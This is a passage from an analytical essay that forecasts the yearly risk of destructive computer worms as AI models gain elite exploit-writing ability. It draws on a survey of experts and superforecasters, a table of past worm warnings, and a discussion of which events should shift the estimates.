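The survey also asked people to estimate the overall risk directly, without multiplying anything. Halstead and Righetti ran it in two waves with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, included 13 superforecasters and eight experts, though two of the experts answered only a short version. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 13 superforecasters and four experts.

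In the first wave, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that at least one destructive worm would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. With no further progress in AI, the medians were about 12 percent for experts and 5 percent for superforecasters. If AI gave moderately skilled hackers elite exploits, through a model that anyone could download and that had no safeguards, the medians rose to 41 and 15 percent.

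NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 to do that much damage, so the base rate is one in 17 years, or about 6 percent a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 5 percent is close to that. The experts started with a higher estimate, but both groups roughly tripled their initial figures.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone had read a 16-page summary of Halstead and Righetti's argument that elite exploits are the bottleneck. The summary left out their estimates to avoid influencing the answers, but anyone convinced by the argument would expect a big jump once the bottleneck was gone. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts. Because the questions were hypothetical, nobody will ever score most of the answers, so the usual reward for accuracy is missing.

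The experts' answers don't fit together very well either. In the second wave, the median expert gave lone hackers no chance of doing the rest of the work even if they had an exploit, so by those numbers, giving them elite exploits adds nothing. The 29-point jump in the first wave must then come from elsewhere, perhaps from criminal teams and second-rank states, or from an assumption that such an AI would do the rest too. Part of the mismatch may reflect how few experts answered the second wave.

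The answers on total damage are the least believable. The median expert expected $15 billion of worm damage in 2026 without better AI and $67 billion with it. The superforecasters' medians were $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti reject the baselines of $15 billion and $10 billion as implausible, because worms since 2009 have caused something like $1 billion of damage a year on average.

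Rare disasters explain much of the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. At the middle of that range, this possibility adds $5.5 billion a year to expected damage, over half of the $10 billion total. Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but using the lower figure here would cut the total by about $5 billion.

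The survey also asked when AI would reach the elite-exploit threshold. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but their later discussion of model capabilities gives 2032 and 2030. They don't explain the difference. In light of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, they say both groups' forecasts "now appear conservative", though they still consider the threshold uncrossed.

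The median respondent in the survey's first wave expected models to reach the threshold in four to seven years, but one came close within a year. Respondents therefore greatly underestimated how fast capability would advance, and they could have checked that part of the forecast against published test results. The conditional estimates may still be sound, but people gave them while picturing a distant possibility.

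### How earlier warnings turned out

People have been forecasting worse worms since 1988, and many of the warnings are specific enough to check.

| Warning | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1989: experts told GAO that Morris's worm could easily have erased files | ILOVEYOU overwrote files in 2000 |
| 2002: a worm could infect nearly all its targets in 15 minutes | Slammer reached 90 percent of its targets in 10 minutes in 2003 |
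| 2002: a "flash worm" could do it in 30 seconds | Nobody has released one |
| 2003: a fast worm could infect a population of 20,000 machines within an hour | Witty infected most of 12,000 in 45 minutes in 2004 |
| 2004: a worst-case worm could do $50 billion of damage | NotPetya did about $10 billion in 2017 |
| 2009: Conficker's authors could do great harm with their botnet | They installed fake antivirus software |
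| 2017: WannaCry's creators could release it again without the kill switch | Others released edited copies, and no second outbreak of that size followed |

The 2004 estimate came from Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, two of the three researchers who had predicted the 15-minute worm. To work out how much defense was worth paying for, they estimated in *A Worst-Case Worm* that a worm attacking widely used Windows services with a highly destructive payload could plausibly do $50 billion or more in direct damage.

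Thirteen years later, two worms fit that description. They did less damage than Weaver and Paxson estimated, but Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of them could have done around $100 billion, so the estimate looks right about what was possible.

The forecast of a worst-case worm gave no date or probability, so it is hard to call it wrong about whether anyone would use one. If the yearly risk had been 10 percent, the chance of 22 years passing without such an attack would have been about one in ten. At 5 percent, it would have been about one in three. The record is therefore evidence against treating the worst case as imminent, but it is weak evidence about whether it could still happen.

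Most of the other warnings were also right about what attackers could do but a poor guide to when, or whether, anyone would do it. The attacks that did happen came five months to 13 years after the warnings, and some of the predicted attacks have not happened yet. The list isn't a fair sample, because people remember warnings that came true and researchers tend to warn about things they can already simulate.

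Recent elite exploits show the same gap between ability and use. In a preliminary count, Halstead and Righetti identify nine that were used in attacks from 2020 to 2025, none of which became a destructive worm. One was a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange servers in 2021. Microsoft considered it suitable for a worm, but a hacking group backed by the Chinese state used it against tens of thousands of organizations without releasing anything that spread by itself.

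Even if each exploit had a 10 percent chance of becoming a worm, it would be unsurprising for none of the nine to become one. Most of them belonged to states and spyware companies, which gain more from quiet access than from destruction. EternalBlue was also held by a state for quiet access until it leaked. An open-weight model that writes elite exploits would give the same ability to many more people at once, including the kind of lone hackers who released many of the early worms.

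### What should change a forecast

A sensible starting estimate for the chance of a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya is about 6 percent a year, based on one leak in 17 years. This is slightly above Halstead and Righetti's 4 percent and well below the numbers implied by their respondents' answers. The events below should change this estimate, some of them by a lot.

The release of an open-weight model as good at exploits as Mythos Preview, with no working safeguards, should double or triple the chance, to between 12 and 18 percent. The survey respondents multiplied their estimates by about three, and the risk model gives a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 if every team and state gains elite exploits. Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027, so a forecast for 2027 should already include much of the increase. The theft of a leading company's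 model would justify the same increase.

A year without a worm after such a release should barely lower the estimate. A quiet year is likely whether the true chance is 18 percent or 6 percent, and it favors the lower figure by only about 1.15 to 1. It would take about 17 quiet years to favor that figure by ten to one. Waiting for worms to settle the question would take too long, which is a good reason to watch for earlier signs.

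Years without a destructive worm do help settle larger disagreements. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 4 percent yearly chance that some hacker team would release a destructive worm if it could, while the median expert estimate is 60 percent. Once teams clearly have the ability, each year without such a worm favors the lower estimate by 2.4 to 1, and three such years favor it by about 14 to 1. One destructive worm from a criminal gang would favor the higher estimate by 15 to 1.

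An arrest could change these forecasts as much as an outbreak. Halstead and Righetti give lone hackers who have an elite exploit only an 8 percent chance of being able to build the rest of the worm, and that is the main limit on the risk from them. If police traced a worm as competent as Shai-Hulud to one person working alone, that estimate would look much too low. Raising it to 50 percent increases the risk from lone professionals with AI from 1.7 to almost 11 percent a year. More of the usual npm worms from unknown authors should change the forecasts little, because they mostly steal credentials and enter without exploits.

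Patching data could lower the forecast. The most useful figure would be the share of machines that install a fix before an exploit for the flaw exists, measured separately for ordinary computers, servers and devices that people rarely update. If most fixes for flaws that AI finds reached well over half of the affected machines by then, the toy example above suggests that better searching would start to help defenders. Faster reporting of flaws without faster repair should shift the forecast slightly toward attackers.

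A worm that spreads through fully updated Windows machines with default settings should change the expected damage more than the probability. Halstead and Righetti's upper limit of $150 billion rests partly on the belief that modern defenses would catch much of what got through in 2017. If that belief were wrong, little else would support the limit.

The adaptive worm needs a separate estimate because no published model includes it. Another laboratory success on a network full of planted weaknesses should barely change that estimate, since Guan and colleagues have already demonstrated one. A test on a monitored, segmented network would be far more informative, whether or not the worm spread. An adaptive worm that reached even a few hundred machines outside a laboratory would be even stronger evidence, because it would mean that somebody was willing to release one and that ordinary defenses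 had failed to stop it early.
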